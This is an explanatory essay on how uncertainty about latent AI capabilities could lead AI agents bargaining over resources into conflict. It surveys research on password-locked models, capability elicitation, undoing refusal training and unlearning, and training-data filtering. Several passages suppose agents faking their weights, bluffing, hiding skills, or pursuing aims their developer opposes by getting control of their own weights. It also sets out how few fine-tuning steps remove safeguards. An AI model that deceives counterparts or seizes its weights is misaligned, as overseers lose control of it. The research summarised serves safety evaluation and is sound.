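# Latent capability and realizable strength as signals in bargaining between AI systems

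## How uncertainty about strength leads to conflict between AI systems

When two AI systems bargain over something both want, such as computing power or money, the terms each will accept depend on what it expects to get if the talks fail. That expectation depends on how strong each system is, which is hard to judge from outside. A system can have latent abilities, which its behaviour does not show because training suppressed them or nobody has brought them out yet. It is unclear how much bargaining power these abilities give, since using them first takes compute, time and training data. It is also unclear whether a rival would learn more about them by examining the system's internals or by watching it perform.

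*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. It lists private information, which one agent has and another lacks, among the factors that can lead such agents into conflict.

Suppose two agents, A and B, act for rival firms and dispute a block of computing capacity. A's developers trained it not to break into other people's computer systems, and it doesn't. But the training only suppressed A's skill at breaking in, and a little more training would restore that skill. To decide what to offer A, B has to judge how strong A is, and it may get to examine A's internals first.

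Current AI models are neural networks. A network's response to an input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the outputs score well. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data, to change how it behaves. Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model to comply instead. Weight inspection means anything B could do with A's weights, including reading the numbers, running the model on inputs B chooses, and training a copy to see how it then behaves. Observed performance is what B learns from A's behaviour alone, in tests or past dealings, and A looks harmless if B relies on it.

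### The bargaining range

Political scientists have a model of what happens when one side misjudges the other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used it to study why rational leaders of states fight at all. War is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in.

The model treats war as a lottery. A wins the whole prize with probability p, B wins it with probability 1 − p, and each side bears a cost c whatever the outcome. If the prize is worth 1, A expects p − c from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c. These are their disagreement payoffs, what each expects to get if bargaining fails. A prefers any share above p − c to war, and B prefers any division that gives A less than p + c. Both sides therefore do better than war with any division between those two points, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width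 is 2c, the total cost the two sides save by not fighting. In Fearon's example, two players can each pay $20 for an even chance at $100. Each expects $30 from the fight, so any split that leaves both with more than $30 is better.

Conflict here means whatever A and B do when talks fail, such as sabotage or a cyberattack. Suppose the computing capacity is worth 1 and conflict leaves each of them worse off by 0.1. Suppose also that A wins with probability 0.4 if its skill stays suppressed, and 0.7 if it can get the skill working in time. The figures are illustrative; nobody has measured these quantities.

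| A's chance of winning | A expects from conflict | B expects from conflict | Shares for A that both prefer to conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

A and B can reach a deal under either row if they both believe the same one. (A belief here is the probability a system acts on.) Now suppose A knows that its chance of winning is 0.7, while B believes it is 0.4. A rejects any offer below 0.6 and B offers at most 0.5, so they fight. B's expected payoff is then 0.2, when it could have kept 0.4 by offering A 0.6.

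The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting disappears once A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of A's chances by more than the combined damage that fighting would do to them. Here the estimates are 0.3 apart and the combined damage is 0.2, so no such deal exists. Misjudgment is therefore more dangerous when fighting does less damage. If each side would suffer only 0.02, a disagreement of 0.05 would be enough to rule out a deal.

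Fearon's argument assumes that there is a true probability that A wins, that the prize is divisible, and that neither side is risk-seeking. Computing capacity and money divide easily, but the assumption about risk is less safe for AI agents. Fearon defends it for states by pointing out that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. Training could leave an AI agent with any attitude to risk.

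### Why A cannot just tell B

Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, a principle Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi. Fully rational parties therefore disagree about p only when one of them knows something the other does not. But then they have a reason to share what they know, for example by A announcing that it has the skill, since sharing would reveal a deal that both prefer to fighting.

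But a weaker A would make the same announcement. Suppose B raised its offer from 0.3 to 0.6 on hearing the claim. An agent with no usable skill, which would have settled for 0.3, could double its share by lying. B knows this, so it ignores the claim even when it is true. Fearon proves a version of this result for cases where messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and the side making the demand does not choose its demands at random. In those cases, that side makes the same demand whatever the other side says, and the risk of war does not change.

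His example is from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German state secretary had cabled London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere but had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would have had reason to issue it even if it were bluffing.

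B's disbelief can be reasonable even when it leads to conflict. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is strong, meaning it can use the skill, and B makes one final offer. If B offers 0.6, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.7, but a strong A refuses and B gets 0.2 from the conflict. The low offer gives B 0.6 on average (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 0.4 from the high offer, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 20% risk of conflict. With these numbers, the low offer is better for B as long as it thinks the chance of facing a strong A is below 60%. In Fearon's version, the side making the demand is unsure of the other side's costs of fighting, and its best demand also carries some chance of war unless its own costs are fairly large.

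There is a little evidence from machine learning that agents bargain too hard when information is incomplete. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model that imitated human negotiators. The experiment did not involve either side's strength, so the result is evidence about willingness to risk losing a deal, not about misjudging power.

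A signal can carry information if a weaker party would be unwilling to send it. Fearon lists building weapons and mobilising troops among the usual ways to signal strength, and notes that such steps can themselves raise the risk of war. A strong party may also have reasons to keep quiet about its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had far better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. But they could not change the Russians' minds, because a bare statement about the quality of their forces would have convinced nobody, and explaining how they meant to win would have made winning less likely. A faces much the same problem if its skill depends on a flaw in B's software, because any description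 good enough to convince B would also let B repair the flaw.

Fearon was more cautious about this part of his argument than later users of the model tend to be. He wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theory of concealed capabilities. He also knew of no clear case in which leaders inferred from an adversary's toughness in a crisis that their own side would do worse in a war. If secret capabilities often decided wars, one would expect to find such reasoning in the archives. He thought that many disagreements about power might instead come from bounded rationality, because analysts look at the same facts and reach different conclusions. This matters for A and B because B can learn the facts about A through inspection and still not reach A's conclusions.

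### Letting the counterpart inspect a copy

An AI system might be able to let a counterpart examine a copy of it until the counterpart is satisfied, which a state cannot do with its army. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives this as a reason for optimism about conflict between AGIs, systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. The paper's example concerns commitments, with B checking that A will keep a promise, but the same access would let B search for a suppressed skill. If B found it and raised its estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, the two could settle anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

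The code B receives may be fake. Clifton and colleagues accept that ignoring this risk overstates the case for optimism, and that the existing theory of agents that read each other's code hardly discusses how an agent could get evidence that the code is genuine. They had assumed that very capable systems might solve the practical problems in ways nobody can foresee now, but they add that such systems might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other. They do not claim to know which would prevail. A weak agent could exaggerate its strength by passing off a stronger model's weights as its own, and a strong agent could hide its strength by showing a genuine copy of one model while keeping better models elsewhere.

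Even a genuine copy may reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about two countries on the verge of war. The second country's army is either strong or weak, and the country also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from striking the wrong one, so it does not attack when it has to guess. Inspectors assessing the army would learn where the weak point is. A strong country therefore refuses an inspection that would prove its strength, and if the first country already thought strength unlikely, they go to war. If A lets B inspect its weights, it faces a severe form of this problem, because the file that encodes A's suppressed skill also contains everything B would need to search for inputs that make A malfunction.

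DiGiovanni and Clifton sketch a way for two agents to share private information without leaking more than they agreed to. Copies of both agents go into a sealed computing environment, where they can read each other's full code but cannot act outside. They report back only the results that both sides have agreed to release, and if a copy tries to send out something the other agent refused to disclose, the environment deletes its contents. This would prevent leaks, but it would not by itself prove that the copied code is the code an agent actually runs, which they name as a separate obstacle. In 2023 they also wrote that no AI system was transparent enough for their scheme, and that agents from different developers might be unable to understand each other's commitments when these are only implicit in a network's weights.

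Other research on commitment between agents also raises doubts about relying on source code disclosure. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) suggests that disclosure may be impractical and looks for mechanisms that do not require it. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language-model agents have shown deception as well as cooperation even in games where the players can read each other's programs.

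### Turning an inspection into an estimate

Even if B gets a true copy, and A loses nothing by handing it over, B still has to estimate the probability of winning from what it finds. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that this is unusually difficult. He applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and most of his reasons also apply to a conflict between two AI systems.

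Some of Goldstein's reasons for this uncertainty concern measurement. Developers test models on benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions, and there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers into a probability of victory. Models also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they were tested in. Their plans come from an optimisation process rather than a designer's instructions, so reading the weights gives limited insight into what they will do. Another reason is that the conflict itself would be new. Human armies mostly fight with weapons that have a long history of use, often against opponents they have fought before. A fight over information or control of networks has little precedent, and even a thorough inspection of an AI system can't make up for that. Two of Goldstein's other reasons mostly don't apply when both parties are AI systems: weapons effective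 against humans may do nothing to AI systems, and AI systems decide far faster than people do.

He raises a good objection to his own argument. Both sides may find a strength equally hard to estimate, and then they need not disagree about it. If A and B both think A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, their average estimate is 0.55. Both then prefer any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65 to conflict, so they can settle even if they are badly wrong about who would win.

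Goldstein answers that humans and AI systems may analyse the same data with quite different tools, that humans are likely to be overconfident, and that bluffing works better when nobody has a firm estimate to check it against. The point about bluffing applies fully between A and B. Overconfidence matters between them only if people set B's terms, since the claim is about humans, who may go on thinking of AI systems as docile tools. How far the point about different tools applies probably depends on where the agents come from. Two agents built on the same model would tend to interpret the evidence alike, while agents from rival developers might not.

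His remedies include better benchmarks for the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how networks work internally, and wargames that involve AI systems. He treats the speed at which AI power grows as a separate danger. Benchmarks and wargames would help B most with skills that A can already use. A cannot yet use its skill at breaking in, so to choose between 0.4 and 0.7, B has to judge whether A could get that skill working before the dispute ends.

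## Expressed, latent and realizable capability

Whether A could get its skill working in time depends on how quickly training would improve its performance. For any task, a curve can show the best performance achievable from A's present weights with a given budget of compute, data and time. Expressed capability is the value of this curve at a budget of zero, which is A's performance with its present prompts and tools. Realizable capability is the value at the budget a particular dispute allows. Latent capability is the early gain along the curve, where a little training brings out abilities the weights already hold. Any further gain would require teaching A something new.

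The figures below are invented. They give the share of a fixed set of test networks that two systems could break into.

| Budget | A, whose skill training suppressed | A system that never learned the skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| One hour, 10 examples | 60% | 3% |
| One week, 10,000 examples | 65% | 25% |
| Six months, a large new training set | 90% | 88% |

B can't tell these systems apart by watching them, since both break into 2% of the networks. In a dispute that lasts a day, A would reach about 60% and the other system about 3%. Over six months, the two would reach nearly the same percentage, though only A had any latent skill to begin with. If the dispute ends in ten minutes, A has the same latent skill but no time to realize it.

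The definition of latent capability has to cover only small budgets, because enough training could teach almost any skill to a large enough network. The curve is also an idealisation, because nobody knows the best way to train a model for a given task. Any measured curve is therefore a lower bound on the real one. Compute, data and time are separate quantities, and a method can need very little of one and a lot of another.

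Other researchers define latent capability differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity while it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. That definition suits someone who can run a model but not train it. It fits bargaining less well, because a party that holds the weights will use whichever method takes the fewest resources, and that method varies. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting brought out deliberately locked skills on multiple-choice questions, but a code-writing task needed fine-tuning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) comes closer to the curve by sorting tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a compute limit, from practically impossible to reliably solvable. However, that limit covers only the compute used to run the model, not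 to train it.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

A model that has a skill but doesn't show it can get the same test score as a model that lacks the skill, and training can raise either score. Researchers therefore need another way to tell elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a small image generator had an ability before prompts could elicit it. They trained the model on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted it for a small blue one, which was not in the training data. Well before the prompt worked, they could get small blue circles by adjusting the model's internal representations directly. They compare this to a bilingual person who normally speaks only one of their languages. The experiment used toy pictures, and they hypothesize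 that large models acquire abilities in the same way.

A simple way to check a language model for latent capability is to let it try the same problem many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, and about 24% of its single attempts were right. Training had mainly made correct answers more frequent, though longer training also brought a modest gain in reasoning.

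*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that models trained with the methods of the time stayed within the reasoning abilities of the models they started from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to the fact that if a model never solves a problem, training has no successful attempt to reward. It argues that a well-designed curriculum can overcome the limit.

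B could apply the same check to a copy of A. Repeated successful break-ins would show that A has the skill, but repeated failures would be much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because a model with a suppressed skill may refuse every time.

### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information about a task a model absorbs during training. A model that already has the skill should need to absorb very little.

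The measure starts from the model's loss on an example, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 1/16 means a loss of 4 bits, and a probability of 87% means a loss of 0.2 bits. To compute excess description length (EDL), go through the training examples in order. Record the loss on each example before the model learns from it, then let the model learn from it and move on to the next. When training is over, measure the average loss on fresh test examples. Subtract this final test loss from each recorded loss and add up the differences:

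EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model learns from it, and L is the final test loss. The ℓᵢ add up to the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has the same starting model and trains it in step with the sender. Subtracting what the final model still can't predict leaves the information about the task that the model gained from training.

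Suppose A and the system that never learned the skill both start by giving the correct answer a probability of 1/16. The losses are again invented.

| System | Training examples | Sum of recorded losses | Final test loss | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A | 4 | 4.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| Never learned | 1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
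| Never learned | 4 | 4.0 + 3.9 + 3.8 + 3.7 = 15.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Never learned | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 1,800 | 1.8 |

A reaches a test loss of 0.2 bits after absorbing 4.2 bits of information, while the other system, which lacks the skill, needs 1,800 bits. Total EDL is misleading on its own because after four examples the system without the skill has the lower EDL, having learned almost nothing. The total has to be compared with the improvement in performance. The trend in EDL per example also helps, since it falls steadily for A and rises for the other system. Donoway and colleagues give falling EDL per example as a signature of elicitation and a rising phase as a signature of teaching.

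A single example can help A so much because it only has to select among things A can already do. If A's weights hold 16 equally plausible ways of responding to a task, and each gives a different answer, one example rules out 15 of them. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct responses, and one example shows which kind the task calls for.

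They add that even a yes/no label can carry many bits in this way. That is true of a very surprising label, but a yes/no answer gives a learner at most one bit on average, so single examples should work best when the answers are long. The results in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) fit this. One demonstration was often enough to unlock hidden skills on tasks that call for a long text, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred.

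Shuffling the labels is a useful check on EDL. The model can still memorise shuffled labels, but they contain no pattern that would help on the test, so EDL drops to almost zero. But EDL also depends on the training method, so values can be compared only if the method stays the same, and the theory doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. A model that only has to learn the expected answer format also shows a burst of learning at the start, which can look like elicitation. Scoring only the answer, and not the words around it, reduces this problem. B would also face the practical difficulty of finding correct examples of the skill it is looking for.

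### How small a change can be enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured how few of a model's parameters (individual weights) have to change to elicit latent capabilities. The researchers trained only small, randomly chosen sets of parameters and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. An S-shaped curve fitted the relationship across different tasks, model families and model sizes. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses this kind of training to test for hidden behaviour.

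*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) varied the amount of information in the training data and measured it with EDL. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When the model already had the capability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a model a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

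Reinforcement learning has produced more extreme results. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the score of a model with about 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on school maths problems by training 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on a single maths problem. Its score on a harder maths test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

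It is doubtful how much of this is mathematical ability. The smaller model was already likely to solve its one training problem before training, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gains from this kind of training to the model learning to format its answers properly. When they rewarded no answers and only trained the model to vary its output more, its score still rose by 27 points. That training contained no information about mathematics, so the ability must have been there before. The gain that Morris and colleagues report depends heavily on how they measure the original model, which scores 88% rather than 76% in another set-up in the same paper. But in that set-up, training 13 parameters still raised the average score across six maths benchmarks from 40% to 50%, while training every parameter raised it to 55%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the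 weights and that only the style of the answers had to change, for instance by becoming longer. They also warn that the result may not carry over to other fields, so it may not hold for breaking into networks.

Finding a tiny change to the weights can also take a lot of computation. Morris and colleagues used 90,000 attempts to set their 13 parameters, going through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each. Wang and colleagues trained their model on one problem, with 1,024 attempts in every training step. That comes to about 100,000 attempts in the first 100 steps, and the model's test scores were still improving after more than a million attempts. If A has one good example and no spare computing power, results like these don't show that it could realize its skill within a day.

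### Hard cases

A model that refuses to write attack code has low expressed capability at attacking. If only the refusal prevents it, a little fine-tuning will raise that expressed capability steeply. But B should interpret A's refusal carefully, because A might refuse users' requests and still use the skill for its own purposes. In that case A needs no training, and the tests didn't create a situation in which it would use the skill.

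The effort needed to elicit a capability can depend on who is trying. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well on tasks such as coding and maths when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone with the password can get the full performance just by including it in the prompt. Anyone else has to find the password or train the model further. In the paper's terms, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. A prompt doesn't count as reasonable if it supplies the skill itself. For example, a prompt testing whether a model can translate French words may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary.

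Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model. Its success is difficult to judge because, if the knowledge returns after fine-tuning, it may have survived in the weights, or the fine-tuning may have put it back. Greenblatt and colleagues see the same ambiguity in experiments that undo safety training. Password-locked models avoid it because their makers know that the skill is still there. If an unlearned model recovers facts that the fine-tuning data didn't contain, that is better evidence that the knowledge survived. A developer's statement that it has removed a skill doesn't settle whether the skill is latent.

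Someone has to teach a model material it was never trained on, but how much teaching it needs depends on what else it has learned. Donoway and colleagues first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then trained them on the target task. The preparation cut the information needed for that task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern of learning changed from teaching to elicitation. A developer could therefore bring an agent close to a dangerous skill that it has never had.

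Better tools can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model doesn't reveal what it would gain from tools, or from software that combines many calls to the model. If A could obtain a program that scans networks for flaws, the gain counts towards A's realizable capability, and the cost of obtaining the program belongs in A's budget. But the gain isn't latent in A's weights, because part of it lies in the program, so B would miss it by inspecting only the weights.

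### From capability to strength

Capability is performance at a task, while strength is the chance of winning a particular contest against a particular opponent. B could therefore know A's whole capability curve and still not know A's chance of winning. Suppose a day of training would let A break into 60% of the test networks instead of 2%. If B's network resembles the test networks, A's chance of winning might rise from 0.4 to 0.7. If B runs different software or has just repaired the relevant flaws, A's chance might stay at 0.4. B can also spend the day training, and if both improve, the odds may not change.

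A's realizable strength also depends on the form of the contest. Suppose an attacker's success rates match those on the 29 maths problems, about 24% with one attempt and close to 100% with 64. If nobody notices failed attempts, the attacker can keep trying and will almost always get in. If the first failure alerts the defender, the attacker gets in only about a quarter of the time, even though its weights are the same. Realizable strength is how much A's realizable capabilities help it in the dispute at hand, given what B can do in the meantime.

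### Whose budget counts

A deployed agent often cannot train its own weights. It can change its prompts, make more attempts and pick up tools, so its curve covers only what those steps can achieve. Its developer has the weights and the hardware to train them, so the developer's curve for the same model may rise much faster. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability is similarly limited to skills that someone could exploit by prompting the model, without fine-tuning.

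The curve B should use depends on whose aims A is pursuing. If A bargains for its firm and the firm would retrain it to win, B should account for the firm's budget and the time people take to approve and test the change. If A is pursuing aims that its developer opposes, a skill that only training can restore is useless to A unless it gets control of a copy of its weights and hardware to train them on. A developer may also be able to retrain A but have legal or commercial reasons not to. B then has to estimate how willing the developer is to retrain A, which it can't learn from A's weights.

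## What it costs to bring out suppressed capability

How much a little training would improve A depends largely on how its developers suppressed the skill. They may have trained A to refuse, trained it to forget, or kept the relevant material out of its training data. Researchers have measured how much further training it takes to undo each of these, mostly to judge whether publishing a model's weights is safe. They used small models and narrow tests, so their figures are only a rough guide to how much training a system like A would need.

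### Refusal training

Refusal training takes the least effort to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that safety fine-tuning and similar methods have often failed to withstand more than a few dozen steps of training aimed at reversing them. (A step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of examples.) Even safeguards designed to resist tampering fail within several hundred steps.

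This is probably because refusal training barely changes the underlying skill. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that further fine-tuning on a relevant task quickly revives the hidden capabilities. Training for a harmless purpose can also remove safeguards, so a firm that adapts a model to its own documents may accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

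These step counts measure how soon a safeguard fails, not how well the model then performs the task. If A's developers only trained it to refuse, its skill at breaking in is probably nearly intact.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to remove the knowledge itself. In one common method, representation misdirection, developers train the model so that text on the unwanted topic produces a fixed pattern of noise in its internal activity, while other text has the same effect as before. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to 7-billion-parameter models in *Beyond forgetting*. On four-option questions about hazardous biology and computer security, one model's accuracy fell from 54% to 26%, barely better than guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58% to 56%. They say the noise obscures the model's access to the knowledge,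 which leaves open whether the knowledge is still there.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether memorised text leaves a trace in a model after unlearning. They trained a small network to recite one sentence, applied five published unlearning methods, and fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity. After each method, the classifier could still pick out the memorised text perfectly. This doesn't show how easily the sentence could be recovered. In a related experiment, they deleted the feature that the classifier relies on from a larger model, and the model could still recite its memorised texts, so that feature is not what produces the recitation.

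*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the knowledge itself returned. The researchers took models that had learned thousands of facts about invented authors and made them unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of those facts. They then trained the models for one pass on the facts they should have kept, the forgotten facts, or both. The recall score is the largest share of an answer that a model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning, so a score of 0.75 means that the model needs only the first quarter.

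The scores below are for models with 3 billion parameters, averaged over the three amounts of forgotten material. Gradient difference and negative preference optimisation both train a model to make the forgotten answers less likely. Forget-retain pruning, which Chen and colleagues introduce, zeroes a small share of the weights that matter mainly for the forgotten facts.

| Unlearning method | Before further training | After kept facts only | After forgotten facts only | After both |
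|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never learned the facts) | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 |

Training on both sets raised the misdirected model's score from 0.054 to 0.755. The same training raised the score of a model that had never learned the facts from 0.064 to 0.082. The two models had scored almost the same beforehand, so nearly all of the difference must come from knowledge that survived the unlearning. This is the clearest measured case of two systems that look alike in tests but respond very differently to a little training.

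Having the forgotten material makes a large difference, though a somewhat smaller one than the table shows, because the amount of training changed along with the data. Training on the forgotten facts alone took only about 50 steps, and adding the much larger set of kept facts meant many more.

Some knowledge returns even when the retraining data excludes the forgotten material. Chen and colleagues also tested a 14-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about computer security. It got 58.3% right originally and 47.9% after unlearning by misdirection. One pass of training on data outside the forgotten topic raised its score to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss. But the unlearning had been mild, removing only about a third of the model's lead over guessing. The shortest training runs took about half an hour for a 1-billion-parameter model and over an hour for the 14-billion-parameter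 one.

Newer unlearning methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents a method that resists prompting well. Two standard jailbreak prompts extracted the forgotten facts only 2% to 3% of the time. But one training pass over the forgotten material, 40 to 400 questions with answers, cut the method's overall score by 69% on average. The score of its main rival fell by 61%.

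That overall score combines how much a model has forgotten with how well it still performs elsewhere. The score started at about 0.8, so a fall of 69% leaves about 0.25. If the model's other abilities were unharmed, the probability of the forgotten answers must have risen again to very roughly 80%. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran this test only once per setting, on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They describe the attack as a stronger threat than prompting because the attacker needs both the weights and the original data.

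Pruning did best in the table but also did the most damage. The pruned model scored 0.499 on general usefulness, compared with 0.658 for the model that never learned the facts. Chen and colleagues stopped after a single pass, so pruning may only have slowed the recovery. It is unclear how far any of these results apply to A, because the models learned isolated facts about invented people in a short round of fine-tuning, and a skill developed over months of training may be stored quite differently.

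### Predicting how easily knowledge returns

Unlearned models differ widely in how much they recover, and it would be useful to know, without running the training, how hard the knowledge is to restore. Chen and colleagues argue that this depends more on which weights unlearning moved than on how far it moved them from their original values.

They reason that when training updates a weight, the size of the change is proportional to the activity of the input that the weight acts on. If an input is active on the forgotten text but inactive on everything else, training on other text can't change the weights that act on it, so any edits unlearning made to them will survive. Training on other text can easily reverse edits to weights that both kinds of text use.

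Their predictor, the forget-retain alignment gap, turns this into a score:

Gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D lists the squared change that unlearning made to each weight. F lists each weight's importance for the forgotten text, calculated as the weight's size times the ratio of its input's activity on forgotten text to that input's activity on other text. R is calculated the same way, but with the ratio inverted. The cosine measures how closely the patterns of two lists match, regardless of their overall size.

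Suppose a network has two weights of size 1. The input to the first is four times as active on forgotten text as on other text, and the reverse is true for the second. F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). If unlearning changes only the first weight, D is (1, 0) and the gap is 0.94. If it changes both equally, D is (1, 1) and the two cosines are equal, so the gap is 0. This second edit is easier to undo than the first, even though it moves the weights further.

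Across 30 unlearned models, the gap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, so models with a higher gap score tended to recover less. The correlation for distance was −0.36. Leaving out the pruned models, which Chen and colleagues built on the same principle, barely changed the correlation for the gap (−0.74) but brought the one for distance close to zero (−0.10). The calculation takes 25 seconds for a model with 1 billion parameters.

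The predictor is better at separating broad types of unlearning than at ranking similar methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it gives very low scores to every method that spreads small changes over most of the weights. Of the four methods in that group, misdirection has the highest average score, which should predict the least recovery, but it recovers the most. The calculation also needs the model's weights from before the unlearning and a sample of the forgotten text. B would have neither if A's developer gave it only a copy of the current model.

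### Leaving the material out of training

If a model never saw material on a subject during training, it may have no suppressed capability in that subject to bring out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents containing terms linked to hazardous biology from the training data. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents.

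They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models twice on 24,453 documents on the subject, which took 10,000 steps, about 305 million tokens and roughly 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted topics.

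Restoring a filtered skill is therefore closer to teaching than to elicitation. It can still take relatively little training, since the 305 million tokens are less than a thousandth of what the models were first trained on. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very much, and argue that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. The biology documents come from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

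Even without further training, the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of ability. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were not consistently harder to tamper with. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can block precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, but not general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Breaking into networks probably takes both precise knowledge of software flaws and general programming ability, and no developer of a coding model would filter out ordinary programming.

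### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much hacking skill can survive such a filter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026 after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the release version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Moonshot said it would publish the new model's weights by 4 November, which would let anyone with enough hardware train it further.

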